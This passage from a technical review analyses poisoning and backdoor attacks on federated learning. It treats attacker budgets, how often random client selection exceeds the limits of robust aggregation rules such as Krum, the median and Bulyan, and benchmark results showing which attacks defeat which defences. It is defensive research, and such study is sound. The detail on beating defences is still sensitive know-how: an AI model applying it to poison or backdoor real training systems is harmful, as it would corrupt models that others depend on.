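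## What makes up an attacker's budget?

The attacker share *M* gives the proportion of clients an attacker controls, but not what those clients can do. *OptiGradTrust* (2025) tests its defence with up to 30 percent of clients compromised. At that level, a paper could describe two of its attacks as "30 percent malicious", although the compromised clients act differently in each. In one, each compromised client gives wrong labels to half of its examples, so 15 percent of all labels are false if all clients hold equal amounts of data. In the other, the compromised clients multiply their updates by ten. If 100 clients take part and every update would otherwise have size 1, the 30 compromised clients' updates have a total size of 300, against 70 for the honest clients.

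The rest of the budget is the attackers' share of the clients in each round, how much data they hold and poison, how far they may enlarge their updates, how many rounds they attack in, whether they cooperate, and what they know about honest updates.

### What each part of the budget buys

An attacker who compromises more clients takes part in more training rounds and supplies a larger share of the updates averaged into the model. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, trained a model on digits handwritten by 3,383 people, 30 of whom took part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to read certain writers' sevens as ones. The backdoor worked much better with 3.3 percent of clients compromised than with 0.33 percent. They concluded that success declines below about 1 percent, but this threshold is rough because their main comparison used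 only those two shares.

A small share of clients can hold a large share of the data. Shejwalkar and colleagues let a data-poisoning client hold up to 100 times as much data as an average honest one. If 0.1 percent of clients held that much, they would have about 9 percent of all training examples. In a round with nine average clients and one such attacker, weighting updates by data size would give the attacker 92 percent of the total weight. The extra data would help the attacker even with equal weighting, since Shejwalkar and colleagues found that training on more flipped labels also makes the update larger.

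Attackers who poison more of their own data teach the model the backdoor faster, but they risk lowering its ordinary accuracy. In the experiments of Dao and colleagues, attackers poisoned about a third of their image data but all of their text data, and accuracy on tweets fell by more than 3 percent when the attack began. Although *M* was 10 percent in both cases, the high success rates on text therefore came from a much larger budget than the main image results, and they also relied on scaling.

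When the server limits the size of updates, how much an attacker gains by scaling up its update depends on how that limit compares with the size of honest updates. In the experiments of Sun and colleagues, 90 percent of honest updates had a size below 2 in most rounds. One attacker among 30 clients has to multiply its update by about 30 to replace the model, so a limit of 10 allows a change of only 0.33 before scaling, and a limit of 3 allows 0.1. With one attacker in every round, a limit of 3 stopped the backdoor and hardly affected ordinary accuracy, but a limit of 5 was not enough by itself.

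Chen, Zhao and colleagues argue that a realistic attacker would not scale its updates, because scaling can reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs and the server may notice it. They assume that the server can inspect individual updates because five of the nine industrial platforms they surveyed lack secure aggregation. However, some of those five offer other kinds of encryption, which might also hide the updates.

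Attacking in more rounds lets the attacker restore what honest training has erased. How much this helps depends on the attack. The backdoor attack in *Venomancer* (2024) reached 99.8 percent success on CIFAR-10 when used in every round and 96.5 percent when used in every tenth. In *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (2022), the attacker submitted one update in each of 100 rounds chosen at random from the first 500, or 2 percent of all updates in that period. In one CIFAR-10 run with uneven data, an ordinary backdoor kept a success rate of about 25 percent after the attack, while a method that anticipates other clients' updates kept about 65 percent with the same number of submissions.

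Attackers who cooperate can pool their data, agree on a trigger or divide an update among themselves. The distributed attack works best when all the clients holding a part of the trigger pattern attack in the same round. If four of 100 clients hold the parts and the server picks ten clients at random, it picks all four about once in 18,700 rounds. Cooperation also takes time. Dao and colleagues point out that attackers who use computed triggers have to keep sending each other the current trigger, and that IBA makes clients train until the trigger works well enough, which could hold up the round.

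Finally, an attacker who knows the honest updates can work out exactly what to submit. Some published attacks rely on this knowledge, but Chen, Zhao and colleagues consider that impractical, because the attacker would have to wait for the slowest honest client and might miss the upload deadline. Shejwalkar and colleagues make the weaker assumption that attackers estimate honest updates by training on the compromised clients' original data. Controlling more clients improves that estimate. Papers also differ on whether the attacker knows the server's defence. Sun and colleagues assume the attacker knows the exact size limit, while Dao and colleagues assume the attacker doesn't know the aggregation rule.

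### How many attackers are in a round?

If every client trains in every round, as is common in cross-silo training, the attackers' share of each round is *M*. If the server picks clients at random, the number of attackers in a round, *f*, varies, and we can calculate how often each number occurs.

The server can choose *n* of *N* clients in $\binom{N}{n}$ ways, all equally likely. *MN* of the clients are compromised. A selection with exactly *f* attackers combines *f* of these with *n* − *f* of the honest clients, so

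$$P(f) = \frac{\binom{MN}{f}\binom{N-MN}{n-f}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

The number of attackers in a round follows the hypergeometric distribution when the server picks clients at random. Suppose 20 of 100 clients are compromised and the server picks ten. There are 4,845 ways to choose four attackers and about 300 million ways to choose six honest clients, so about 1.46 trillion selections contain exactly four attackers. Dividing by the 17.3 trillion possible selections gives 8.4 percent. Adding the chances of five to ten attackers gives an 11 percent chance of four or more. Krum's guarantee covers at most three attackers in a round of ten, so it would not apply in those rounds.

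| Compromised clients out of 100 | Average in a round of ten | No attacker | Four or more | Five or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 33% | 0.8% | 0.07% |
| 20 | 2 | 10% | 11% | 2.5% |
| 30 | 3 | 2% | 35% | 14% |

Tripling the attacker share from 10 to 30 percent triples the average number of attackers per round, but makes rounds with four or more attackers about 42 times as common. Many papers use the simpler binomial distribution, which treats each pick as independent, as if the server could pick the same client twice. The difference is negligible when *N* is much larger than *n*. In this example, with 10 percent of clients compromised, the binomial gives a 1.3 percent chance of four or more attackers in a round, instead of 0.8 percent.

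An event that is rare in any one round can become likely over a whole run. If it has probability *q* in each round, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* rounds is 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*T*</sup>. With 20 percent of clients compromised, attackers make up at least half of a ten-client round 2.5 percent of the time, but the chance that this happens at least once in 100 rounds is 92 percent.

The estimated probability that a defence fails is very sensitive to the number of attackers in a round that counts as too many. *FedVal* (2023) considers rounds of 30 clients, with 10 percent of all clients compromised and a defence that works as long as no more than 40 percent of the clients in a round are attackers. The defence should therefore fail only with 13 or more attackers, but the paper describes adding up the probabilities from nine. The probability of at least one failure in 1,000 rounds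 is 87 percent when counting from nine attackers and 0.2 percent when counting from 13.

Larger rounds protect the server because the attackers' share stays closer to *M*. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, calculated how many clients the server should pick so that, with probability *p*, attackers stay below half in every one of *T* rounds. It is enough to have

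$$n \ge \left\lceil \frac{\ln\big(4T/(1-p)\big)}{D} \right\rceil + 2, \qquad D = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\big(4M(1-M)\big)$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. For 500 rounds and 99 percent certainty, this gives 26 clients per round when *M* is 10 percent, 57 at 20 percent and 143 at 30 percent. If the formula asks for more clients than exist, the server has to pick them all. The formula errs on the safe side. In an experiment with 30 of 150 clients compromised, a robust rule failed when the server picked fewer than 30 per round, well below the 57 that guarantee an honest majority.

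*DROP* (2025) uses a closely related bound but applies it to the wrong event. According to its formula, when 20 percent of clients are compromised, attackers would make up half or more of a ten-client round at least 89 percent of the time. The true figure is about 3 percent, and the 89 percent is a lower bound on how often honest clients hold the majority.

Shejwalkar and colleagues state that the number of clients per round has no effect on robustness. This seems to contradict Allouah and colleagues, but the two papers studied different attacker shares. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested shares up to 1 percent, where attackers would almost never fill half of a round of 25 or 50 clients. Allouah and colleagues tested 10 and 20 percent, where small rounds are dangerous.

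A server can also compare clients across rounds. *FedLNS* (2026), a defence for language models, records clients from past rounds and applies the hypergeometric formula to that record. If 20 of 100 clients are compromised, a record that covers more than 40 different clients can't have an attacker majority, no matter how many attackers were sampled in each round.

### Fixed and random participation

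Many simulations instead place a set number of attackers in every round, or one at regular intervals. Sun and colleagues compared this approach with random selection by setting the interval to 1/(*Mn*) rounds, which keeps the average number of attackers the same. With 3.3 percent of clients compromised (*M*) and 30 clients per round (*n*), the fixed schedule puts one attacker in every round, while random selection would leave about 36 percent of rounds without any. The results were similar, though attacks were slightly more effective under the fixed schedule. Sun and colleagues used that schedule for their remaining tests because it made the effect of each attack easier to see.

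*Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) also defends fixed schedules, arguing that they reduce random variation when researchers compare methods. This argument assumes that no round has more than one attacker and that compromised clients are a small part of the population. The first assumption fails in a common set-up where ten of 100 clients are compromised and the server picks ten each round, because 26 percent of rounds then have two or more attackers.

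Chen, Zhao and colleagues object that fixed participation overstates what an attacker can do. This is true if the experimenter places more than *Mn* attackers in each round, or if the attack depends on attackers participating regularly. But a fixed schedule can also make a defence look better than it is. Suppose a defence withstands up to three attackers among ten clients. If every round has exactly two, the attackers never exceed that limit. If clients are selected at random and the average is still two attackers per round, they exceed it in 11 percent of rounds.

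*Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2024) used 40 clients, four of them compromised, and picked ten at random in each of 30 rounds. Attackers could therefore make up anywhere from 0 to 40 percent of a round's clients. By the formula above, 30 percent of rounds would have no attacker, and the chance of at least one round in a run including all four is about 7 percent. Two runs could thus involve quite different attacks, even though attackers make up 10 percent of all clients in both.

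When malicious clients are selected at random, the compromised clients can change between rounds. *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that its simulation program, Flower, kept the proportion of malicious clients fixed but could change which clients they were, so a client could act honestly in one round and attack in another. This would matter for any defence that judges clients by their past behaviour, and it doesn't represent an attacker who controls a fixed set of devices.

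### Two published examples, recalculated

Chen, Zhao and colleagues use two calculations to argue that attack papers assume too much. In both, the server picks ten of 100 clients per round.

In the first, an attack needs at least four compromised clients in a round. They calculate that the attacker must control at least 71 of the 100 clients to have a 99 percent chance of this. That would be correct if the server could pick the same client more than once, but it picks ten different clients, so the hypergeometric formula applies and the minimum is 69. With 69 compromised clients the chance is 99.1 percent, and with 68 it is 98.9 percent.

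The correction is small, and an attack that needs four attackers in nearly every round still requires control of most of the population. However, much of this result comes from the 99 percent requirement. An attacker who accepts an even chance in each round needs 36 clients. With 20, about one round in nine includes the four attackers needed, which may be enough for a backdoor that lasts.

The second example is an attack that lasts five consecutive rounds. Because the server picks 10 percent of clients each round, Chen, Zhao and colleagues put the chance at 0.1<sup>5</sup>, or 0.001 percent, and call it almost impossible. This is the chance that the server picks one particular client five times in a row, but an attacker who controls several clients usually needs only one of them to be picked in each round.

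If ten of the 100 clients are compromised, the chance that a round includes at least one of them is 67 percent. The chance of this happening five rounds in a row is 0.67<sup>5</sup>, or about 13 percent, more than 13,000 times the published figure. If the attacker can wait for such a streak, the first one takes about 19 rounds on average, compared with about 111,000 rounds for one given client. The published figure is therefore right for an attacker who has a single client or must use the same client every time, but it greatly understates the chance for an attacker with 10 percent of clients.

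### What a paper needs to state

Attacker shares can be compared between papers only if the papers also report the rest of the attacker's budget. *Blockchain-based Federated Learning with SMPC Model Verification Against Poisoning Attack* (Kalapaaking, Khalil and Yi, 2023) simulated ten hospitals that jointly classify medical images, with one to five of them flipping labels. With one malicious hospital in ten, accuracy fell by 7 percent on one dataset and 9 percent on the other. In the dog-to-cat experiment of Tolpegin and colleagues, the same attacker share lowered overall accuracy by less than one point.

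The larger loss in the hospital experiment might come from scaling, which the threat model allows, or from flipping a class that makes up much of the data. Kalapaaking and colleagues don't report a scaling factor or say which class the attackers flipped, so we can't tell. The table compares their set-up with two that are described more fully.

| Budget item | Tolpegin and colleagues, label flipping | Dao and colleagues, backdoors on CIFAR-10 (main tests) | Kalapaaking and colleagues, label flipping |
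|---|---|---|---|
| All clients (*N*) | 50 | 100 | 10 |
| Clients per round (*n*) | 5 | 10 | Apparently all 10 |
| Compromised share (*M*) | 2–50%, usually 10% | 10% | 10–50% |
| Attackers in each round | Random | Random | Apparently all |
| Data per attacker | About 1,000 images | 500 images at most | An equal share |
| Part of that data poisoned | One class, about 10% | 20 of every 64 examples | One class, size not stated |
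| Scaling | None | None | Allowed, factor not stated |
| Rounds open to attack | All 200 | 300 | Not stated |
| Cooperation | Same two classes | Shared triggers and updates, separate data | Not stated |
| Knowledge of honest updates | None | None | Not stated |

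## Why is an attacker share of 20 to 30 percent treated as demanding?

Researchers often compromise a fifth to a third of the simulated clients and present the result as a severe test. Several robust aggregation rules are proven to tolerate almost half, but only if the number of attackers in a round stays below a fixed limit and honest clients resemble each other. Small rounds can break the first condition and uneven data the second, so even 20 or 30 percent can be too much. Habit is also a big reason researchers choose 20 percent in particular.

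### Why no rule can withstand half

An aggregation rule's breakdown point is the share of bad updates at which it loses its guarantee. To find the median's breakdown point, suppose ten clients each send one number, and honest training would produce 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, up to 1.0. The median of ten numbers is the average of the fifth and sixth in order, here 0.55. An attacker takes over the clients with the highest values, one after another, and has each send −100.

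| Attackers | Fifth and sixth values | Median | Average of the remaining honest values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.4 and 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.3 and 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.2 and 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 5 | −100 and 0.1 | −49.95 | 0.30 |

With up to four attackers, both middle values come from honest clients, so sending −1,000,000 instead of −100 would not change the median. With five, one of the middle values comes from an attacker, who can move the median as far as they like. Even with fewer than five, the median falls further below the honest average as attackers are added, from 0.05 below it with one attacker to 0.20 below it with four.

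A cleverer rule would also fail once half of the clients are attackers. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (2022) gives a short proof of this. ("Byzantine" is the usual term in this literature for a participant that may send anything.) Half of the clients report −1 and the other half report +1. If the first half are honest, the right answer is −1, and if the second half are honest, it is +1. The server receives the same numbers in both cases, so any answer it gives is wrong by at least 1 in one of them.

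### Where each rule's guarantee ends

The trimmed mean drops 2*f* values for each parameter, so it needs 2*f* < *n* to have anything left to average.

Krum requires 2*f* + 2 < *n*. It scores each update by its distance to its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours. Up to *f* of these may be attackers, and the condition ensures that at least one is honest. Blanchard and colleagues use this to show that even if Krum selects an attacker's update, that update can't be far from the honest ones.

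Bulyan, the two-stage rule from *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018), needs *n* ≥ 4*f* + 3. The first stage selects *n* − 2*f* updates, which may include those from all *f* attackers. The second stage drops another 2*f* values for each parameter, leaving *n* − 4*f*, which the condition keeps at three or more.

| Rule | Condition | Most attackers among 10 clients | Most attackers among 100 clients |
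|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 2*f* < *n* | 4 | 49 |
| Trimmed mean | 2*f* < *n* | 4 | 49 |
| Krum | 2*f* + 2 < *n* | 3 | 48 |
| Bulyan | 4*f* + 3 ≤ *n* | 1 | 24 |

In a round with 100 clients, 20 attackers are within the limits of all four rules, but 30 are too many for Bulyan. With ten clients, even two are too many for Bulyan. For the other three rules, these conditions don't explain why 20 percent is considered demanding, because they allow more than 40 percent in large rounds.

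Krum's guarantee also depends on how much honest updates vary. In the proof by Blanchard and colleagues, the typical distance between an honest update and the true gradient has to be smaller than the gradient's length divided by a factor that grows with the number of attackers. For ten clients, the factor is 4.8 with one attacker, 6.0 with two and 9.1 with three, so honest updates have to agree almost twice as closely for Krum to withstand three attackers as to withstand one.

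The limits also assume that the server sets *f* high enough. If it trims two values from each end in the ten-number example and three clients send −100, one of the bad values survives and the trimmed mean is −16.4. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) avoids this problem in its experiments by assuming that the operator knows the exact number of compromised devices and sets the rule to match. A real operator has to guess, and guessing too high also has drawbacks.

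### How often chance exceeds the limit

Random selection can raise the number of attackers in a round above these limits. The table shows the percentage of rounds in which this happens when ten of 100 clients train in each round.

| Rule and its limit | 10% compromised | 20% compromised | 30% compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulyan (1 attacker) | 26% | 64% | 86% |
| Krum (3 attackers) | 0.8% | 11% | 35% |
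| Median and trimmed mean (4 attackers) | 0.07% | 2.5% | 14% |

When rounds are small, Bulyan has no guarantee in most of them at an attacker share of either 20 or 30 percent. This is a good reason to treat that range as demanding for small rounds.

The table assumes that the server sets each rule to its highest possible limit. A server would do much worse if it trimmed only as many values from each end as the average number of attackers per round. With 10 percent of clients compromised and one value trimmed from each end, attackers would outnumber the values trimmed from one end in 26 percent of rounds. This would rise to 32 percent of rounds with 20 percent compromised and two values trimmed from each end, and to 35 percent with 30 percent compromised and three trimmed.

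Exceeding the limit in one round removes the mathematical guarantee against a large error in that round, but it doesn't necessarily ruin the model. Attackers who only flip labels may be unable to cause such an error.

The argument from chance also weakens as rounds include more clients. If the server picked 100 clients from a very large population with 30 percent attackers, the attackers would exceed Krum's limit of 48 in fewer than one round in 10,000. Bulyan's limit of 24 is the only one they would still exceed often, in 13 percent of rounds if 20 percent of the population were compromised and in 89 percent if 30 percent were. Chance plays no part when every client trains in every round, as in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, where the server combined the models of all 100 devices each time.

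### What protection costs honest clients

A trimmed mean set to withstand 20 percent attackers discards 40 percent of all values, and one set for 30 percent discards 60 percent. Suppose 20 of 100 clients are attackers and all send very low values. The server removes those 20 values, but also the 20 highest, which come from a quarter of the honest clients. With 30 attackers, it removes the values of 30 of the 70 honest clients. If nobody attacks, all the discarded values come from honest clients. Bulyan keeps only 20 of 100 values for each parameter when set for 20 attackers.

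Yin and colleagues proved an upper bound on the resulting error. With *n* clients, *s* training examples per client and a share β trimmed from each end, the bound grows like

$$\frac{1}{\tfrac{1}{2}-\beta}\left(\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{s}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{ns}}\right)$$

if we leave out constants and slowly growing terms. For 100 clients, the bound doubles when β rises from 10 to 20 percent and doubles again at 30 percent. From 30 to 40 percent, it grows by a factor of 2.5. The formula applies only if the clients' data come from one distribution, and since it is an upper bound, the accuracy that a given server loses may be far smaller.

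The measured loss of accuracy is small when clients hold similar data. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) trained a digit classifier on MNIST with 20 clients and no attackers. With evenly mixed data, plain averaging reached 98.8 percent accuracy, Krum 98.0 and the median 97.7. An operator might well accept a loss of about one point in exchange for protection.

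The loss can be larger when clients' data differ. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* split the data so that each group of devices received extra examples of one class. Without an attack, a neural network trained on MNIST had an error rate of 11 percent with Krum and 6 percent with the trimmed mean. On tissue images from patients with colorectal cancer, the error rates were 29 percent with Krum and 17 percent with the trimmed mean.

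### How uneven data lower the limit

Rules such as Krum and the median are meant to pick a value typical of most clients, but when clients' data differ, there may be no such value. Karimireddy and colleagues illustrate this with clients that each hold either −1 or +1. If six of 11 clients hold −1 and five hold +1, the average is about −0.09, but the median is −1, and the five clients with +1 have no influence on it. If five honest clients held each value and the eleventh client were an attacker, the attacker could set the median to either value without sending anything unusual. The median is supposed to tolerate up to five attackers among 11 clients, but in this case one could decide the result.

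In training without an attack, when some MNIST classes were much rarer than others and different clients held different classes, plain averaging still reached 98.8 percent accuracy, but Krum fell to 89.9 percent and the median to 80.4 percent. According to Karimireddy and colleagues, the models trained with Krum and the median had learned only the two or three most common classes.

They then made five of 25 clients (20 percent) malicious and had all five send copies of one honest client's update, which is called a mimic attack. No filter can single out the copies, because an honest client sent the same update. The table shows accuracy on a version of MNIST with classes of equal size. It includes results for the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates.

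| Rule | Similar clients | Each client holds different classes | Different classes, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 93.2% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 90.4% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Median | 90.8% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 92.9% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centred clipping | 93.2% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

When clients had similar data, every rule handled 20 percent attackers easily. With uneven data, the same share of attackers lowered Krum's accuracy by 53 points, even though five attackers among 25 clients is well within its limit of 11. Centred clipping, which starts from an estimate of the average and limits how far each update can move the result away from it, lost less than two points. It was the most accurate robust rule in this test, although it had the lowest proven limit, at 10 percent attackers. A breakdown point indicates when a rule may fail in the worst case, but it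 is a poor guide to which rule will do best against a given attack.

Karimireddy and colleagues propose a remedy called bucketing, which randomly sorts the updates into small groups, averages each group and applies the robust rule to the averages. The averages resemble each other more than the original updates do, but one attacker contaminates a whole group. If five of 25 clients (20 percent) are attackers, they can contaminate five of 13 groups, or 38 percent, when the groups have two members. With groups of three, they can contaminate five of nine, which is more than half.

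The paper's formula for the largest safe group size divides the highest attacker share that the rule can withstand by the actual attacker share and rounds down. For the median, which can withstand just under one half, this allows groups of four when 10 percent of clients are compromised and groups of two at 20 percent. At 30 percent it allows only groups of one, which is the same as no bucketing, so the remedy is no longer available.

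### A lower limit for every rule

Karimireddy and colleagues argue that a server can't tell whether an odd update comes from an attacker or from an honest client with rare data. They proved that this causes an unavoidable error, which grows with the attacker share and with the differences between honest clients. In *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023), Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues proved that some of these differences also lower the breakdown point.

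They describe the differences with two numbers, *G* and *B*. If $g_i$ is the gradient of honest client *i* and $\bar g$ is the average over all honest clients, they assume that

$$\text{average of } \lVert g_i-\bar g\rVert^2 \;\le\; G^2 + B^2\,\lVert \bar g\rVert^2$$

*G* covers disagreement that remains when the model is as good as it can be for the honest clients as a whole. *B* covers disagreement that grows with the size of the average correction. No rule can then guarantee a bounded error unless

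$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2}$$

The limit is the familiar one half when *B* is zero, one third when *B*² is 1, and one quarter when *B*² is 2. An attacker share of 30 percent becomes too large once *B*² reaches about 1.33, and a share of 20 percent does once *B*² reaches 3.

A small example shows where the formula comes from. Suppose 12 clients train a model in which one parameter matters only for recognising dogs. Three honest clients have photographs of dogs and send a change of +1 for this parameter. Six other honest clients have no dog photographs and send 0. The other three clients are attackers and send −1. The server receives three changes of +1, three of −1 and six of 0, and it can't tell which group of three is malicious. The attackers are only a quarter of all clients, but they are half of those that send a nonzero change for this parameter.

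The example matches the formula exactly. The nine honest clients have an average change of 1/3, and their average squared distance from it is 2/9. That is twice the square of 1/3, so *B*² is 2 and the limit is 1/4, or three clients in 12. If three of the six honest clients without dogs were removed, leaving six honest clients in total, *B*² would be 1 and the limit would be 1/3, or three clients in nine.

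Even below the limit, some error is unavoidable. Allouah and colleagues proved that, for a standard class of simple training problems, this error is at least proportional to *G*² times *f* / (*n* − (2 + *B*²)*f*). The table gives the fraction for different attacker shares.

| Attacker share | *B*² = 0 | *B*² = 1 | *B*² = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| 20% | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
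| 30% | 0.75 | 3.00 | No guarantee possible |

At 10 percent, the columns differ little. Raising the share from 20 to 30 percent roughly doubles the minimum error if *B* is zero, but multiplies it by six if *B*² is 1. This is a stronger argument than the conditions for individual rules, because it holds for any method the server might use and doesn't depend on small rounds.

The theorem is hard to apply because *B* is difficult to determine for a real group of clients. Allouah and colleagues found tight values hard to obtain even for a simple model on MNIST, and estimated them with a rough method. The theorem also describes the worst case, and a particular dataset and attack may be far from it.

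In one of their experiments, ten honest clients each held a single class of MNIST digits, and one to nine attackers sent reversed updates. Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median all failed once the attacker share passed one quarter, even though the server first averaged each update with its nearest neighbours to make the updates more alike. With ten honest clients, one quarter falls between three attackers (23 percent) and four (29 percent). In the other experiment, seven honest clients each held a single data point for a linear regression, and three attackers tried four attacks. The trimmed mean, with the same averaging step, coped with this 30 percent attacker share despite the extreme differences between clients' data.

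Part of the problem may also disappear with a large model. If the model can fit every honest client's data at once, the honest clients' gradients all shrink to zero together, so *G* is zero and an attacker's update stands out more as training goes on. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training can then reach the best model despite the attackers. The proof requires *B*² to stay below a limit that halves each time the attacker share doubles, so a 20 percent share is again harder to defend against than 10 percent.

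### How 20 percent became the usual figure

The arguments so far are reasons to worry about attacker shares between 20 and 50 percent, depending on the rule, the size of the rounds and the data, but none of them singles out 20 percent. Khan and colleagues use 20 percent in their own tests because it is "a common benchmark in prior studies" and keeps their results comparable.

They cite four earlier works: the defences FLTrust and FedRecover, an attack they call Dyn-Opt, and the attack in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*. The last is the oldest, and its default setting was 20 compromised devices out of 100. The table lists it with other papers.

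| Year | Work | Compromised clients | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Yin and colleagues | 2 of 40, and 1 of 10 | 5% and 10% |
| 2019 | *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* | 20 of 100 | 20% by default |
| 2020 | Karimireddy and colleagues | 5 of 25 | 20% in the main tests |
| 2020 | Tolpegin and colleagues | 1 to 25 of 50 | 2–50%, usually 10% |
| 2025 | Rahman and colleagues | 2 to 8 of 20 | 10–40% |
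| 2025 | Khan and colleagues | 20 of every 100 | 20% by default |

The table covers too few papers to establish who started the habit, and it shows that 20 percent was never universal. Yin and colleagues proved guarantees for attacker shares up to one half, but in their tests with flipped labels, attackers made up at most 10 percent.

An attack is more impressive if it works with a small share of attackers, while a defence is more impressive if it withstands a large one. The 2019 attack used 20 attackers among 100 devices, far below the nominal limits of Krum, the median and the trimmed mean, and so showed that staying below those limits didn't protect a model. An author who takes the 20 percent from an attack paper to test a defence may then describe as severe a share that was meant to be modest.

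Comparability is a good reason to agree on some standard figure, but it isn't evidence that this figure is difficult or realistic.

### When 20 percent is an easy test

The 2019 experiments also show that the attacker share alone is a poor guide to how much damage an attack does. The table gives error rates for neural networks on MNIST digits and on the tissue images. In every column except the first, 20 of 100 devices were compromised. In the last column, the attackers knew the server's rule and all the honest updates, and wrote their own updates to push the model in the opposite direction to honest training.

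| Rule and dataset | No attack | Random updates | Flipped labels | Crafted updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean, digits | 6% | 7% | 7% | 23% |
| Median, digits | 6% | 6% | 16% | 32% |
| Krum, digits | 11% | 10% | 10% | 77% |
| Trimmed mean, tissue | 17% | 25% | 37% | 69% |
| Median, tissue | 17% | 20% | 17% | 63% |
| Krum, tissue | 29% | 30% | 43% | 81% |

A test of Krum on digits with flipped labels would correctly find no loss of accuracy with 20 percent attackers. When the same number of devices sent crafted updates instead, the model got more than three quarters of the digits wrong. Attackers who couldn't see the honest updates, and knew only what their own devices would have sent, still raised Krum's error rate on digits to 75 percent. With the trimmed mean, the same lack of knowledge reduced the error rate from 23 to 14 percent.

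Flipped labels more than doubled the trimmed mean's error on the tissue images but had no effect on the median's. On digits, the median's error rose and the trimmed mean's barely changed. A result for one aggregation rule and dataset therefore can't be generalized to another, even when the attack and the attacker share stay the same.

If the server uses plain averaging, a much smaller share can be as hard a test as 20 percent, because attackers can make up for small numbers by enlarging their updates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed this on CIFAR-10, where model replacement by 1 percent of clients matched data poisoning by 20 percent.

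The comparison can reverse against a rule that ignores extreme values, such as the median. In the ten-number example, one attacker lowers the median from 0.55 to 0.45, whether it sends −1 or −1,000,000. Enlarging the update gains the attacker nothing, so the number of compromised clients matters far more. A defence tested only against model replacement by 1 percent of clients may therefore have faced an attack that is severe for averaging but mild for the median.

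Attacks also have no fixed ranking from easy to hard. Zhang and colleagues class random and reversed updates as simple attacks that need few resources and that rules such as Krum and the median can handle well. But reversed updates defeated both rules in the experiment by Allouah and colleagues in which each honest client held a single class of digits.

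## How do defences fare, and what does a good result prove?

A defence that stops one attack on one dataset may fail against another attack or on another dataset, as Krum did when attackers sent crafted updates instead of flipping labels. The best evidence therefore comes from benchmarks that test many defences against many attacks under the same conditions. The broadest, FLPoison by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, covers 2,040 settings by combining 15 attacks, 17 defences, two datasets (MNIST and CIFAR-10), two training methods and two ways of dividing the data (evenly, or by a Dirichlet split with parameter 0.5).

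FLPoison compares two training methods, and all clients train in every round. Clients train five times as long before each averaging step in one method as in the other. With the longer training, attackers control four of 20 clients, or 20 percent. With the shorter training, they apparently control 24 of 50, or 48 percent, which is one client more than Krum's guarantee allows and over twice Bulyan's limit. FLPoison's averages weight both methods equally, so they don't represent either attacker share.

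The table shows how the attacks that poison data performed, averaged over the defences.

| Attack | Attack success, MNIST | Main-task accuracy, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | Main-task accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping, one class to another | 26.6% | 91.5% | 9.1% | 70.1% |
| Backdoor, plain pixel trigger | 73.3% | 94.2% | 74.2% | 69.7% |
| Backdoor, distributed trigger | 39.6% | 93.3% | 63.3% | 69.3% |
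| Backdoor, edge-case trigger | 59.7% | 84.5% | 40.5% | 66.2% |
| Model replacement | 58.4% | 69.9% | 57.3% | 63.4% |
| Neurotoxin | 52.2% | 82.9% | 25.5% | 69.0% |
| Alternating minimisation | 43.0% | 88.6% | 5.1% | 58.2% |

Alternating minimisation alternates between training the backdoor and training the update to look ordinary. On MNIST, it and every other elaborate attack did much worse than the plain pixel trigger. Zhang and colleagues think the plain trigger did better because it has almost nothing to tune. The elaborate attacks have several settings that must be tuned to the dataset and training method, and a bad choice weakens the backdoor or ruins the training. In one of the four combinations of training method and data split, model replacement left MNIST accuracy at only 53.2 percent, too low for an operator to release the model.

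The set-up probably helped the plain trigger too. Attackers who contribute a fifth of the average in every round don't need the enlarged updates of model replacement and gain little from Neurotoxin's durability. The ranking could well be different for an attacker who controls 1 percent of clients and takes part only occasionally.

In a separate test on MNIST, Zhang and colleagues used 5, 10 and 24 attackers among 50 clients (10, 20 and 48 percent). As the share rose from 10 to 48 percent, accuracy under three model-poisoning attacks fell by 15 to 35 percent. Three backdoor attacks hardly changed ordinary accuracy at any share, but their success rose with the share by 4 to 37 percent, with the smallest rise for the edge-case trigger. The test included no share between 20 and 48 percent, so it can't show whether 30 percent is much harder to withstand than 20.

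### What the averages hide

An operator runs only one defence, so an attack's average success across many defences can mislead. An attack with a 50% average might succeed half the time against every defence, or it might always beat half of them and never beat the rest. FLPoison's results for individual defences are closer to the second case. The table gives the average success of the seven attacks above, and the accuracy that remained under eight model-poisoning attacks that aim for general damage.

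| Defence | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy under model poisoning, MNIST | Accuracy under model poisoning, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 76.7% | 57.9% | 62.4% | 57.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 69.2% | 62.2% | 59.1% | 61.8% |
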